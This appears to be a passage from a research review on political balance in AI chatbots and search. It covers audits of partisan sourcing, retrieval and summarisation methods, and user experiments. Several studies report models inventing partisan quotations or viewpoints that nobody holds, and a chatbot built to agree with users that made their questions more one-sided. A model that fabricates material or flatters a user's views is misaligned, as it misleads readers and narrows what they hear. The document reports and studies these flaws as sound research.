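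A model can average near the middle by writing balanced texts, as GPT usually did, or by writing one-sided texts that cancel out across issues. The average is the same, but a reader who asks about one issue gets both sides from a balanced text and only one from a one-sided text. The scoring method also affects which party looks closest to the model. Parties could score only −2, −1, 1 or 2 on an issue, so a perfectly neutral model, with 0 on every issue, would be closest to whichever party gave the mildest answers, whatever that party's politics.

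Even so, the study is good evidence that models behave differently from one another and that US results don't necessarily apply to other countries. According to Bruinsma and colleagues, a similar study of the United States found that every model leaned towards the Democrats. Bruinsma and colleagues' prompts were also single requests with no earlier conversation. Bruinsma says in the press release that the next step is to find out what happens once a chatbot has a user's history.

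### One-sided and flawed answers

Unlike these tests, the DeepTRACE audit by Venkit and colleagues (2025) measured how often AI search engines give only one side of a debate when answering from retrieved sources. It counted an answer to a debate question as one-sided unless the answer included points both for and against. By that measure, AI search engines and "deep research" tools, which read many pages before writing a report, were often one-sided. The standard is easy to meet. An answer with one argument for universal health care and one against would pass, even though Poole-Dayan and colleagues found nine viewpoints on that question. An answer that opens with "yes" and gives the opposing case much further down would also pass.

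Other audits combine several kinds of fault in one figure, which makes it hard to tell what went wrong. Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained a factual error, so at least half of the election answers must have failed only on bias or choice of sources.

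The 90% figure doesn't separate those two. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, by one of the experts who worked with Forum AI, lists a clear partisan lean and a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet among the possible flaws. An answer that explains every viewpoint fairly could therefore fail because of one link, and a designer would need to fix the retrieval. The designer would need to fix the writing instead if an answer had no errors and cited only respected newspapers but failed because it took a side.

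### Partisan sites that look like local news

Before the US midterm elections, NewsGuard, a company that sells credibility ratings for news sites, tested seven chatbots with prompts involving 12 partisan sites that look like local newspapers, six on the left and six on the right. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one such site. The chatbots described a cited site as partisan in only one answer.

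Two of the sites covered Alaska's Senate race. American Independent Media runs The Alaska Independent, and One Nation, a group aligned with the Republicans, runs The Alaska Navigator. A voter couldn't learn this from either site's name. If a chatbot cites both, it might seem to have used two local papers. If it cites neither, it might miss what each party's allies are saying. The most useful answer for a voter would probably cite both and explain who runs them.

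ChatGPT cited partisan sites most often, in 17 of its 24 answers (70.8%), and Grok least often, in 7 of 24 (29.2%). The other five chatbots ranged from 37.5% to 54.2%. With only 24 answers each, these rates are close enough that their order could be due to chance. Because the prompts involved these particular sites, the overall rate of 48.2% isn't an estimate for election questions in general, for which the rate could be much lower.

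Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. No answer cited both kinds, so 48.2% cited one or the other. NewsGuard points out that the progressive networks were publishing much more often at the time. A chatbot that picked recent local articles without regard to politics would also have cited more of them, so the gap doesn't necessarily show a preference for the left.

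The audit measured which sources chatbots cited, not which viewpoints they presented. An answer that took only the date of a debate from The Alaska Navigator and one that repeated the site's case against a candidate would each count as one citation. A more worrying finding is that 7.7% of answers, or about 13, named only a partisan site in their text, whatever links they listed at the end. Readers who didn't look at the links would have seen a single partisan source, with no warning.

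Credibility ratings wouldn't necessarily solve this. Only about half of the sources that Grossman and colleagues checked had one, and new sites are especially likely to be unrated. The Alaska Independent registered its website on May 30, 2026, less than four months before NewsGuard published its audit. A site can also report accurately but choose its stories to help a political party.

NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem it found. In May 2026 it announced that its browser extension, which costs $4.95 a month, would show its ratings next to the sources in ChatGPT and Gemini. Novaknown cites a February 2026 Pew survey in which 13% of US adults said they get news from chatbots. Those who don't pay for the extension see the same links without the ratings.

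## Whether a system can find and summarise viewpoints faithfully

Audits of finished answers reveal errors, but often not which step caused them. To present viewpoints faithfully, a system has to list them, retrieve documents for each one, classify the documents' stance, write the summary, attribute each claim to the people who make it, and check the result. All three positions depend on these steps. An automated version of AllSides' news page would have to find and sort articles without editors. An answer that every side accepts would have to put each side's case in words its holders recognise. A system that weighs the evidence for each viewpoint would have to find those viewpoints first.

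### Listing the viewpoints

A system can take its list of viewpoints from what a language model contains or from texts that people have written. The first method is quicker, but it misses many viewpoints. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied 195 debates in which The New York Times had invited several people to answer the same question in short essays. They put each question to five models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and MiniMax, and reduced every essay to its main argument. They counted an argument as unique if it didn't substantially overlap with any other from the same group, human or AI. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'.

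One debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models argued that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop trying to make everything sterile. Two of the nine human writers argued something similar, but others wrote about the lives saved by hand washing, advertisers who exploit social anxiety, and religious purification. Someone who asked a second model for another opinion would probably have got the same one.

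These models wrote one essay at a time, but a summary should contain several viewpoints. Kim and colleagues also asked each model for a set of essays that differed as much as possible. A typical model then recovered only 50% to 55% of the distinct human arguments. All five models together recovered 73.9%. They found 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8% of those that a single writer had made.

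The varied essays also included arguments that no human writer in the debate had made. These made up between 40% and 52% of their main arguments, depending on the model. Each debate had only about five human writers, so many of these arguments probably have supporters elsewhere, but some could be viewpoints nobody holds. Finding out would take a survey like the one Poole-Dayan and colleagues used to measure coverage.

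Working from people's own texts avoids some of this guesswork. *ARGCMV* (Gurjar, Goyal and Chandrasekharan, 2025) used GPT-4o mini to extract the key points from debates on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people try to change a poster's mind. Two of the researchers checked about 130 arguments. One found at least one missing point in 15.7% of them, and the other in 17.1%. Most omissions came from long arguments that made many points. The researchers agreed only weakly about which arguments had a gap (0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), so people also find it hard to decide which points belong on the list.

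Models can also list too many viewpoints. In *PERSPECTRA*, Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) asked models to count the distinct opinions in a passage, and the models tended to overcount. Such a system might list the same argument about taxes twice because two people worded it differently. The models also misread concessions. "Universal health care would save lives, but we don't have enough doctors" opposes the policy but opens with a supporter's point, so a system that misreads it could count an opponent as a supporter.

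### Different articles with the same stance

The top results for a query often repeat one another. The usual remedy is maximal marginal relevance (MMR), a formula from 1998 that builds a list one document at a time. At each step it adds the document with the highest score:

score(d) = λ × Sim(d, q) − (1 − λ) × max Sim(d, s)

Here d is a candidate document, q is the query and s is any document already on the list. Sim measures how similar two texts are, and "max" means only the closest match on the list counts. λ ranges from 0 to 1. At 1 the formula ranks by relevance alone, and lower values penalise documents that resemble one already chosen.

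Suppose a search for "universal health care" finds these five articles, the system has room for three, and λ is 0.5.

| Article | Stance | Relevance | Similarity to A | Score for second place | Similarity to D | Score for third place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: taxes would rise | Opposes | 0.90 | – | chosen first | – | – |
| B: taxes would rise (another outlet) | Opposes | 0.88 | 0.95 | −0.035 | 0.40 | −0.035 |
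| C: higher taxes, but lower costs overall | Supports | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.025 | 0.45 | 0.025 |
| D: waits would grow | Opposes | 0.80 | 0.40 | **0.200** | – | – |
| E: people would lose private insurance | Opposes | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.150 | 0.50 | **0.125** |

Article A comes first because it is the most relevant. D comes second because its score, 0.5 × 0.80 − 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.200, is the highest of the remaining articles. E comes third with a score of 0.125, calculated using the larger of its similarities to A and D, 0.50.

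MMR selected three articles that make different arguments, as intended, but all three oppose universal health care. Ranking by relevance alone would have returned A, B and C, which include a supporter. MMR dropped article C because it answers the argument about taxes and so shares much of A's vocabulary. Direct replies to an argument are often the most useful thing to read beside it, and a formula that penalises similar wording can remove them.

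*Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives*, a 2024 benchmark by Hung-Ting Chen and Eunsol Choi, tested MMR on real documents. MMR improved the coverage of viewpoints in only four of eight combinations of search method and document collection, and in all eight it lowered the share of retrieved documents that contained any of the viewpoints. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reported that MMR consistently made rankings worse in specialised collections, though it measured relevance rather than coverage of viewpoints.

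### Searching for each viewpoint

A more direct method is to run a separate search for each viewpoint. Chen and Choi had GPT-4 write several viewpoints on a question, used each one as a query, and took the top document from each search in turn, skipping duplicates. When they searched with a statement for or against a proposal, they got more documents that took the same side. The method makes use of this weakness in search systems, because queries with different slants can compensate for one another.

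Their score, MRecall@5, gives a question 1 if the top five documents together contain every listed viewpoint and 0 otherwise, then averages over all questions. This is strict, since five articles that covered four of the five viewpoints on health care would score 0, the same as five copies of one article. However, most questions in the benchmark list only two viewpoints, one for and one against, so a system can often get full marks by finding one document for each.

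Separate searches improved this score in six of the eight combinations. With one of the better search methods and a large snapshot of the web, they raised it from 30.6% to 33.7%, almost the same gain as from MMR. With the same search method on pages from Google's results, they lowered it from 26.4% to 24.8%. The strongest search model in the study scored only about 40%, without either technique.

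Newer projects have harder tests and more elaborate searches. *MULTI3IR* (2026) has about 105,000 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, with an average of five viewpoints each. The task is to retrieve at least one document for every viewpoint. Many people go to Stack Exchange for practical advice, so a system that scores well on this test may not do as well on political questions. *Beyond Single Embeddings* (2025) uses several searches for questions with more than one answer. *DIVERGE* (2026) starts with an answer, has a model write a question that the answer would fit, and searches for that question. The system then revises the answer from a chosen viewpoint, with instructions to correct errors and qualify unsupported claims. All these methods still rely on someone or something to supply the viewpoints, and would find any others only by chance.

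### Sorting documents by stance

A system can also retrieve documents in the ordinary way and then choose among them by stance. *Factual Yet One-Sided* describes such a filter. A small classifier labels the top 20 documents as supporting, opposing or neutral, and the filter keeps the two highest-ranked supporting documents, two opposing and one neutral. If a group has too few documents, the filter searches down to the 50th result. If there still aren't enough, it fills the remaining places with the next highest-ranked documents, whatever their stance. In the health care example, this filter would have kept article C.

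The classifier scored 0.97 on neutral documents, on a measure where 1 means no errors. It scored about 0.85 on supporting and opposing documents, and most of its errors were mistaking one for the other. This is the worst kind of error for this design because if the filter puts an opposing article in one of the two supporting places, the writing model gets three opposing articles and one supporting article, with no indication of the imbalance.

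To test the filter, the researchers added accurate but one-sided documents to a large collection and had Claude Opus 4.8 answer 210 contested questions using the collection. GPT-5 mini scored each answer as 1 (supporting), 0 (neutral) or −1 (opposing).

| What the system did | Average with extra supporting documents | Average with extra opposing documents |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.373 | −0.325 |
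| Told the model to weigh both sides | 0.256 | −0.291 |
| Applied the stance filter | 0.153 | 0.038 |
| Applied both | 0.024 | 0.019 |

The extra documents made up about 19% of the debate documents on each topic. The filter corrected much more of the slant than the instruction did, which makes sense, because an instruction can't supply arguments that are missing from the documents.

As in Bruinsma and colleagues' study, an average near zero can result from one-sided answers that cancel out. The filter also counts only stances, so its two opposing articles could both be about taxes. Its fixed quotas would produce false balance on a settled question, though the researchers used only questions without a widely accepted answer.

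### One merged neutral text

Once a system has its documents, it can combine them into one neutral text or keep the sides apart. In *NeuS*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2022) tried combining them, using the models of the time. They collected 3,564 AllSides roundups and trained a model to write the AllSides staff's summary of each roundup from its three articles. In one version, the model wrote a neutral headline first and used it to guide the rest of the summary.

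Lee and colleagues measured slant by adding up the emotional intensity of a text's positive and negative words, excluding any that also appeared in AllSides' own summary. The original articles scored 10.40, the basic trained model 2.85 and the headline version 2.53. Because AllSides' wording counts as neutral by definition, the measure can't detect slant in those human-written summaries.

The headline version produced calmer text but scored lower on an automatic test of faithfulness, which checks whether a summary and its sources give the same answers to the same questions. It scored 46%, compared with 58.5% for the basic model. In one published example, it reported calmly that the House Intelligence Committee had requested documents from 81 people and entities close to President Trump. According to the left-leaning article, the requests came from Democrats on the Judiciary Committee.

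The basic model did worse on the same story. Its whole summary was one sentence from the right-leaning article, which called the Russia investigation ineffective and "quite frankly, a waste of time and taxpayer money". It left out the attribution and the other two articles, so a conservative writer's opinion appeared as the summary's conclusion. Lee and colleagues also tested two older models built to summarise several articles at once, and both invented partisan material. One of them, summarising a story in which Trump called a BuzzFeed report "phony", made up more quotations of him attacking the media.

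Models in 2026 write far better than these, but the example still shows that a sentence copied from a source passes any test of whether the sources support it. A designer should therefore check attribution separately.

### Separate summaries for each side

*AutoJourn* (Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh, 2026) presents a system that takes a Reddit discussion, identifies its topics and uses GPT-4o to write viewpoints that agree and disagree on each topic. The system summarises the agreeing and disagreeing viewpoints separately before writing a third summary that merges the two. Users can read all three, so they can check whether the merged summary leaves out anything in the other two.

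Grammarly, a writing checker, gave the merged text 85.7 out of 100 for fluency. The agreeing and disagreeing summaries scored 90.2 and 93.5 separately, and 88.1 when pasted together. The margins of error are 3 to 5 points, so merging may have reduced fluency, but not by much. Fluency has little to do with whether the summaries are faithful, and only another language model checked their faithfulness.

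A less obvious weakness is in the earlier step of writing the viewpoints. Ghosh and colleagues compared two methods, one of which gave GPT-4o extra documents to draw on. They chose the one without the documents because its viewpoints differed more in meaning, as measured by the same kind of text similarity that MMR uses. But a model can make its viewpoints more varied by inventing some, as Kim and colleagues found. A reader of AutoJourn can compare the merged summary with the separate ones, but would have to go back to the Reddit thread to check whether anyone there said those things.

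Separate summaries also make it easier to notice when one side gets stronger prose. AutoJourn's two fluency scores show no clear sign of this, but a fluent argument can still be weak. Kim and colleagues found that human writers often supported their arguments with specific cases, such as the flood damage from Hurricane Sandy, while models relied more on general principles and unnamed "research". Even among essays with the same main argument, 41.0% of the human writers' supporting points were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. If a system took one side's reasons from a good article but had to generate the other side's itself, the first summary would have specific evidence and the second only general claims, even though both could be the same length and equally polite.

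### Summaries that invent agreement

A model that merges conflicting accounts may settle the conflict without telling the reader. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (Creanga, Dinu and Dinu, 2026) tested this on the Night Attack at Târgoviște in 1462, when Vlad the Impaler's forces raided the camp of the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II. Romanian and Turkish Wikipedia articles disagree about the attack, including whether it succeeded. The researchers extracted claims from both, matched the ones that conflicted, and had a model write summaries under four different instructions. A separate run of a language model scored each summary from 0 to 1.

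| Instruction | Neutrality | Conflict preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise these sources | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Write a diplomatic report acceptable to both sides | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Write as a peer-reviewed historian | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Preserve the conflict, say which source claims what, and don't resolve it | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Under the plain instruction, the model often picked one side's version and presented it as what happened. It almost never did this under the other three instructions. Asking for a diplomatic report, which is close to what Stray wants from an AI answer, worked almost as well as explicitly telling the model to preserve the conflict.

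The perfect score mostly shows that the model followed instructions. Creanga and colleagues defined a neutral summary as one that describes the conflict accurately and attributes each claim without endorsing either side, and the last instruction was nearly the same. The test also covered only one event, and no Romanian or Turkish readers judged the summaries. The low score for plain summarising is still a useful warning, because "summarise these sources" is the obvious instruction to give.

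A summary can preserve a conflict between sources without treating every claim as equally likely. If one source reports 15,000 casualties and another 1,500, a good summary would give both figures and their sources, because an average would misrepresent both. If historians have shown that one figure is wrong, the summary should include that too. Creanga and colleagues make the same point and warn about false balance.

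Their study also shows that the language of a search can exclude one side before a summary is written. They examined 119 citations in the Romanian, Hungarian and English articles on another event, the Battle of Posada in 1330, and found only two sources cited in more than one edition. In the Romanian article, 91% of the citations supported the Romanian account. In the English article, 32% supported the Romanian account and none supported the Hungarian one, although English is neither side's language.

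Another way to prevent false agreement is to work out how opinions divide before the model writes anything. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) tried this on film reviews in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*. A model recorded whether each critic liked aspects such as the plot and pacing, and a formula found the overall description with the least total disagreement across critics. A language model then turned that description into prose. Some strong models, including GPT-5, handled disagreement reasonably well without this process, but smaller ones did much worse. Settling the mix of opinions first made the results more consistent across models.

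This could help companies that use small, cheap models for summaries, but film reviews are an easy case. A film's pacing can be good, bad or mixed, and the word "mixed" gives the reader most of what matters. A summary that only described opinions on health care as "mixed" would leave out people's reasons for holding them.

### Training a model to include more viewpoints

Instructions and filters leave the model itself unchanged. Fu and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to train small models for Overton pluralism. In this method, a model writes several answers to the same prompt, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. An answer could earn up to 1.5 points for how many of the viewpoints on a reference list it included, up to 0.3 for keeping its viewpoints distinct, and up to 0.2 for following the required format.

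A second model judged whether a viewpoint in the answer matched one on the list. The two had to be each other's closest match, and each could count only once, so repeating the argument about taxes in new words earned no extra points. In a version without the points for distinctness, the answers kept getting longer during training as the model padded them to get more matches.

The gains were large on Fu and colleagues' own test. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 27.3 out of 100 when prompted for several viewpoints. After training, it scored 47.2 without that prompt. GPT-5.4, a far larger model, scored 39.2 with the prompt. The test questions came from the same dataset as the training questions, which gave the trained models an advantage.

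A fairer comparison uses an adapted version of Poole-Dayan and colleagues' benchmark, which the models hadn't trained on. Qwen3-8B's score on it rose from 0.337 to 0.428, slightly below GPT-5.4's 0.441. On the political questions alone, a trained Llama model with three billion parameters scored 0.387 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.376. That difference is too small to mean much, but the Llama model is small enough that it could run on an ordinary laptop.

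The method rewards coverage and largely ignores validity, so training does not penalise the model for including a distinct viewpoint that nobody holds. The reference lists are also partly artificial, because they come from a dataset of viewpoints that an AI model wrote and people then reviewed. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset may favour the values of majority groups. A model trained this way could learn to reproduce another model's account of what people think.

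### Checking the result

A check of a summary has to look for both omitted and invented points. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) does this by listing the key points in the source and in the summary, then counting how many the summary includes, omits and invents. One method it tested invented fewer points but omitted more, so counting only inventions would have made the method look better than it was.

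Counting key points can still miss errors in how a summary connects them. A summary might mention both a tax rise and a shorter wait for treatment but attach them to the wrong proposals. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) proposes a stricter check for debates in the European Parliament. The check maps the arguments politicians made for and against each proposal, maps those in the summary the same way, and compares the two.

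People can't read every summary, so researchers often use a model to check them. Most of the results above depend on automatic scores, which people checked to varying degrees.

| Study | What produced the scores | Check by people |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and Choi | A small model trained to detect viewpoints | 542 labels, 88% agreement |
| *Factual Yet One-Sided* | GPT-5 mini | Comparison with human-reviewed labels |
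| Lee and colleagues | A list of emotive words and a question-answering test | 50 pairs of summaries, 80% agreement on which was more biased |
| Ghosh and colleagues | A language model and Grammarly | None for the summaries |
| Creanga and colleagues | A language model | None for the summaries |
| Kim and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | 100 pairs of arguments, 93% agreement on whether they overlapped |
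| Fu and colleagues | Two text-comparison models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | Some, for GPT-5.4's quality ratings |

Agreement between models and people is fairly high. In Chen and Choi's study, two people gave the same label 85% of the time, and the model agreed with a person slightly more often. Models therefore seem good enough for narrow questions, such as whether a document contains a given viewpoint.

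Broad judgements of quality are riskier. Kim and colleagues tested six automatic evaluators of the kinds developers use to train or compare models. All six tended to prefer essays with common arguments to essays with unique ones. When a human essay and an AI essay made the same main argument, five of the six clearly preferred the AI's. A developer who used such an evaluator to choose between draft summaries could lose a rare viewpoint that the system had already listed, found and written into a draft.

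The human checks only test whether a model labels texts as a researcher would. Unlike Stray's and Poole-Dayan's surveys, they don't test whether an opponent of universal health care thinks the summary puts his case as he would.

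## Whether the mix of viewpoints changes what people read and believe

A system could summarise every viewpoint on a question faithfully without changing what its users read or believe. Experiments show fairly clearly that one-sided results can push people towards that side, at least when they have no firm opinion to begin with. The effect of a better mix is much less clear, partly because some researchers measure clicks and others measure opinions, and one often changes without the other.

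### One-sided summaries

The most direct test of an AI summary's influence is *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. In April 2025, the researchers showed 2,004 US adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had twelve results in random order: four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. Most pages also had a 100-word summary by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was told to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. The summary used only the headlines and snippets already on the page, so it gave readers no new information.

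The summaries still changed what participants thought. Participants rated the topic on six-point scales, such as from harmful to beneficial. Compared with people who saw no summary, those who saw a summary of the benefits gave ratings 0.38 points higher, and those who saw a summary of the harms gave ratings 0.40 points lower. Each shift is about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how much ratings vary from person to person. The average reader of a favourable summary was more positive than roughly 60% of the people who saw none.

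The harm summaries also affected people's stated intentions, such as whether they would drink raw milk, and their support for policies, each by a little over a fifth of a standard deviation. The benefit summaries had no statistically significant effect on either. The placement of a summary mattered less than its presence. Harm summaries lowered ratings by 0.26 points more at the top of the page than in the middle, but for benefit summaries the difference could have been chance. Placement had no clear effect on intentions or policy views.

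Most people finished the experiment in under five minutes, so it can't show whether the shift lasted until the next day. All four topics were about health, and the favourable summaries had more effect on people who knew less about the topic or trusted AI more. People with settled views on abortion might hardly change their minds. The experiment also didn't test a balanced summary. It shows that a one-sided summary can influence readers even with a balanced list beside it, but not how a balanced summary would have affected them.

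### Biased rankings

People had the same worry about search rankings a decade earlier. In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)*, Epstein and Robertson (2015) reported that biased rankings could shift the voting preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. The five experiments had 4,556 participants in the United States and India, according to *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later paper in the same series.

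Another paper in the series, *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, tested a forerunner of the AI summary by adding an answer box to a page of biased results. People with the box opened 21% fewer results, an average of 3.35 instead of 4.25. The share voting for the favoured candidate shifted by 48.7% with the box and 44.1% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

These shifts are much larger than those from the health summaries, probably in large part because of the participants' starting point. In the group without a box, people's average impressions of the two candidates were almost identical before the search, at 7.10 and 7.07. Afterwards, the favoured candidate's rating had fallen slightly to 6.90, and the other's had fallen to 4.42. The biased results lowered people's opinion of the opponent, whose side of the story was harder to find, but didn't raise their opinion of the favoured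 candidate.

Noticing the bias doesn't necessarily protect people. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* reports that in one of the 2015 experiments, with more than 2,000 people, the 8.6% who noticed the bias changed their opinions more than everyone else. Yet Cau and Tintarev cite a 2017 experiment in which alerts about biased results reduced the effect and led people to click more and look further down the page. These findings are compatible, because the few people who notice bias without an alert may differ from the rest in other ways, whereas an alert reaches everyone.

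The ranking effect isn't universal either. Wang and Liu (2024), in *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search*, describe an earlier study of people with weak or neutral opinions, in which attitude change didn't differ between rankings. This may mean that one-sided results have the most influence when people know almost nothing about a choice, such as one between two unfamiliar candidates, and much less when they already know more.

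### One-sided questions to a neutral chatbot

People can also cause a one-sided selection through the questions they ask. In the experiment by Sharma and colleagues, chat users asked more one-sided questions than ranked-list users, even though the documents were balanced. The researchers suggest that people write longer and more opinionated messages to a chatbot than to a search engine because a conversation feels social. One participant began a question about student debt by calling American colleges overpriced and greedy.

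The slanted questions barely changed people's opinions. On a six-point scale, attitudes moved by less than a tenth of a point on average with every system. In the short essays participants wrote after searching, sentences favoured their original view by about 35 percentage points, whichever system they had used. Sharma and colleagues think the neutral systems may have given fairly balanced answers even to slanted questions.

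Participants then read two new articles, one supporting their view and one opposing it. On a five-point scale, people who had used the ranked list agreed with the supporting article 0.80 points more than with the opposing one. For users of the two chat systems, the gap was 1.79 and 1.89 points. The gap in trust was also wider for chat users, but clearly wider only for those whose system cited its sources. The chat users hadn't changed their minds about health care or student debt, but they seem to have become less receptive to the next argument against their views. Each system had only about 40 users, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

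In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues had some participants use a chatbot that expressed agreement with their views and others use one that expressed disagreement. They compared both chatbots with the neutral one from the first experiment.

| | Agreeing chatbot | Neutral chatbot | Opposing chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess of questions favouring the user's view | 42.9 points | 15.6 points | 12.3 points |
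| Attitude change towards the user's original view (six-point scale) | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Excess of essay sentences favouring the user's view | 51.7 points | 34.8 points | 15.6 points |

The agreeing chatbot made people's questions far more one-sided and may have hardened their opinions slightly. People who used the opposing chatbot asked roughly as many one-sided questions as people who used the neutral one, and their opinions hardly changed. Of the 223 participants, the 75 who used the neutral chatbot came from the earlier experiment, so only the comparison between the agreeing and opposing chatbots is fully randomized.

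### When a system offers balance only on request

These results suggest that few people will ask a chatbot for the opposing case, though many chatbots will give it on request. Across the three systems in the first experiment, about 20% of queries favoured the user's existing view, 5% went against it, and the rest were neutral. Participants made an average of 3.4 queries each, so there was about one query against the user's view for every six people. They also had to write an essay on the topic, which gave them more reason to look at both sides than most people have when they search.

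People may also not realise that they need to ask for balance. Sharma and colleagues had participants rate whether the chatbot was biased towards or against their own view, with 3 as neutral. The agreeing chatbot scored 3.28 and the neutral one 3.05, a difference that could be due to chance. The opposing chatbot scored 2.64, and participants clearly noticed its slant. A user whose chatbot leans her way will probably think it is fair, so she has no reason to ask for balance when she would benefit from it most.

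Users of the chat system with references clicked on an average of 0.43 references per session. A designer who wants people to read an opposing argument therefore has to put it in the answer itself rather than just link to it.

If someone asks for one side's arguments, as did the participant who typed "Tell me about the arguments in favor of sanctuary cities", the system should provide them and could add a sentence or two on the main objection rather than a full debate. Sharma and colleagues suggest other small prompts, such as proposing a follow-up question from the other side or starting with what the two sides have in common. They didn't test these prompts, which may have little effect, since the opposing chatbot didn't change the questions people asked.

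### Four outcomes that studies mix together

A better mix of viewpoints could affect what people click, what they know, what they think about the issue and how they feel about those who disagree. Suppose a supporter of universal health care sees a page with labelled articles from both sides. She opens one by an opponent, learns that some opponents worry about waiting times, still supports the policy, and thinks slightly better of the people who oppose it. A survey that measured only her support for the policy would miss these effects.

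One field experiment covered most of these outcomes. *The consequences of online partisan media* (2021) reports on 1,037 people in a nationally representative US panel during the 2018 midterm campaign. According to the University of Illinois, the researchers asked a third of the participants to make Fox News their browser's homepage for a month and another third to use HuffPost, a left-leaning site. They offered participants incentives for this and for changing which accounts they followed on social media, then tracked about 19 million web visits and surveyed them repeatedly.

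The new homepage changed what people read for at least eight weeks. Their knowledge of recent events rose only briefly. The researchers found little evidence that the change directly affected opinions or feelings, but trust in the mainstream media fell in both groups and was still lower up to a year later.

The experiment changed which news sites people visited but had little effect on their opinions. A study that measured only one of these outcomes would have missed the other, as well as the loss of trust. Because the experiment supplied more partisan news instead of a balanced mix, it can't show what a page like AllSides would do. Still, if a month-long push towards Fox News or HuffPost barely changed what people thought, one well-balanced search page is unlikely to do so.

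### What people click when the results are mixed

When people were offered a mix of news, they read more from the opposing side than the theory of selective exposure would suggest. Gallup/Knight Foundation's *NewsLens 2020* (2021) studied 1,550 people who used an experimental news site between July and November 2020. Each day the site showed them about 100 randomly chosen articles from 11 outlets across the political spectrum. When it displayed the outlets' names, 36% of the articles the average Democrat or Republican opened came from outlets that leaned the same way, 33% from neutral outlets and 31% from outlets on the opposing side.

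Once readers opened an article, they spent about 10 seconds longer on it if it came from a friendly or neutral outlet than if it came from an opposing one, after the researchers adjusted for article length. They were also more than twice as likely to share an article from a friendly outlet. Neither difference appeared when the site hid the outlets' names.

These are averages, so they could include some people who read almost entirely from one side. The participants had also chosen to use a research site that presented both sides every day. At home they might have gone straight to a favourite outlet. Gallup/Knight Foundation cites surveys from 2018 and 2019 in which 61% of Democrats named only liberal-leaning outlets among their top three news sources, and 45% of Republicans named only conservative ones. The most natural explanation is that people read a fairly even mix when they are given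 one but don't seek one out.

Wang and Liu found a similar pattern in search. They gave 1,321 people three rounds of searching on a topic such as zoos or homework, and varied the top six of ten results. On a balanced page, 93% of people in the first round opened at least one result on each side. Only 27% did when the top six all agreed with them, or when the top six all disagreed. The top results influenced people's clicks more than their own opinions did.

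Participants' opinions still had some influence on what they read. When Wang and Liu placed opposing results above agreeable ones, people opened 5.3 results on average, compared with 4.0 on a balanced page, and went further down the list, apparently to find something they agreed with. The study required everyone to open at least three results, so in ordinary use some people might have left the page instead.

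Labels can also influence clicks. In *Explaining Search Result Stances to Opinionated People*, Wu, Draws and colleagues (2023) recruited 203 people with strong views on atheism, school uniforms or intellectual property. One group saw ordinary results, a second saw each result labelled as against, neutral or in favour, and a third saw the labels along with highlighted words that explained them. The top four results were neutral on half the pages and opposed the participant's view on the rest.

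Wu and colleagues measured the variety of each person's clicks with the Shannon index:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of clicks that went to each of the three stances. Someone who opens only articles in favour scores 0, someone who opens two in favour and two against scores 0.69, and an even split between all three stances gives the maximum of 1.10. On the pages that led with neutral results, the average score rose from 0.24 without labels to 0.55 with labels and 0.63 with labels and highlighting. Across both kinds of page, labels clearly increased variety, but highlighting had no reliable additional effect.

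The index may overstate this apparent success for labels. In this study, a neutral article was one with no arguments or with equally many on each side. A person who read one thorough article covering both sides of the school uniform debate would score 0, while a person who read two one-sided articles would score 0.69, perhaps after reading the same arguments. Part of the labels' effect was to draw people away from neutral articles, and whether people learned more as a result depends on what those articles contained.

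Wu and colleagues also used only results that their software had labelled correctly. The software scored 0.72 in testing, where 1 means no errors, so labels on a real search page would sometimes be wrong.

When Cau and Tintarev repeated the test with 257 people and better-designed rankings, labels had a smaller effect. The average index was 0.43 with labels and 0.32 without, a difference that didn't meet their strict threshold for significance. The ranking had a clear effect, with people scoring 0.47 on mildly biased pages and 0.28 on pages that leaned heavily against their own view. Most of what people clicked on in the heavily biased pages disagreed with them, so the lower score doesn't mean they avoided the other side. Those pages did better at getting people to read opposing arguments, while the milder pages did better at getting them to read a variety.

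Of the 257 participants, 49 left without opening anything, including roughly a quarter of those with a heavily biased page and an eighth of everyone else. Cau and Tintarev suggest that seeing so many opposing results put people off. This is plausible, but some participants may have been in a hurry, since this was a short paid task with nothing at stake.

Among the people who did click, labels significantly increased variety. Cau and Tintarev ran this analysis after seeing the data, and it excludes people based on how they reacted to the page, so the remaining groups may no longer be comparable. Together, the two studies make it likely that labels affect clicks, but they don't make a large effect likely.

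### Whether opposing views backfire

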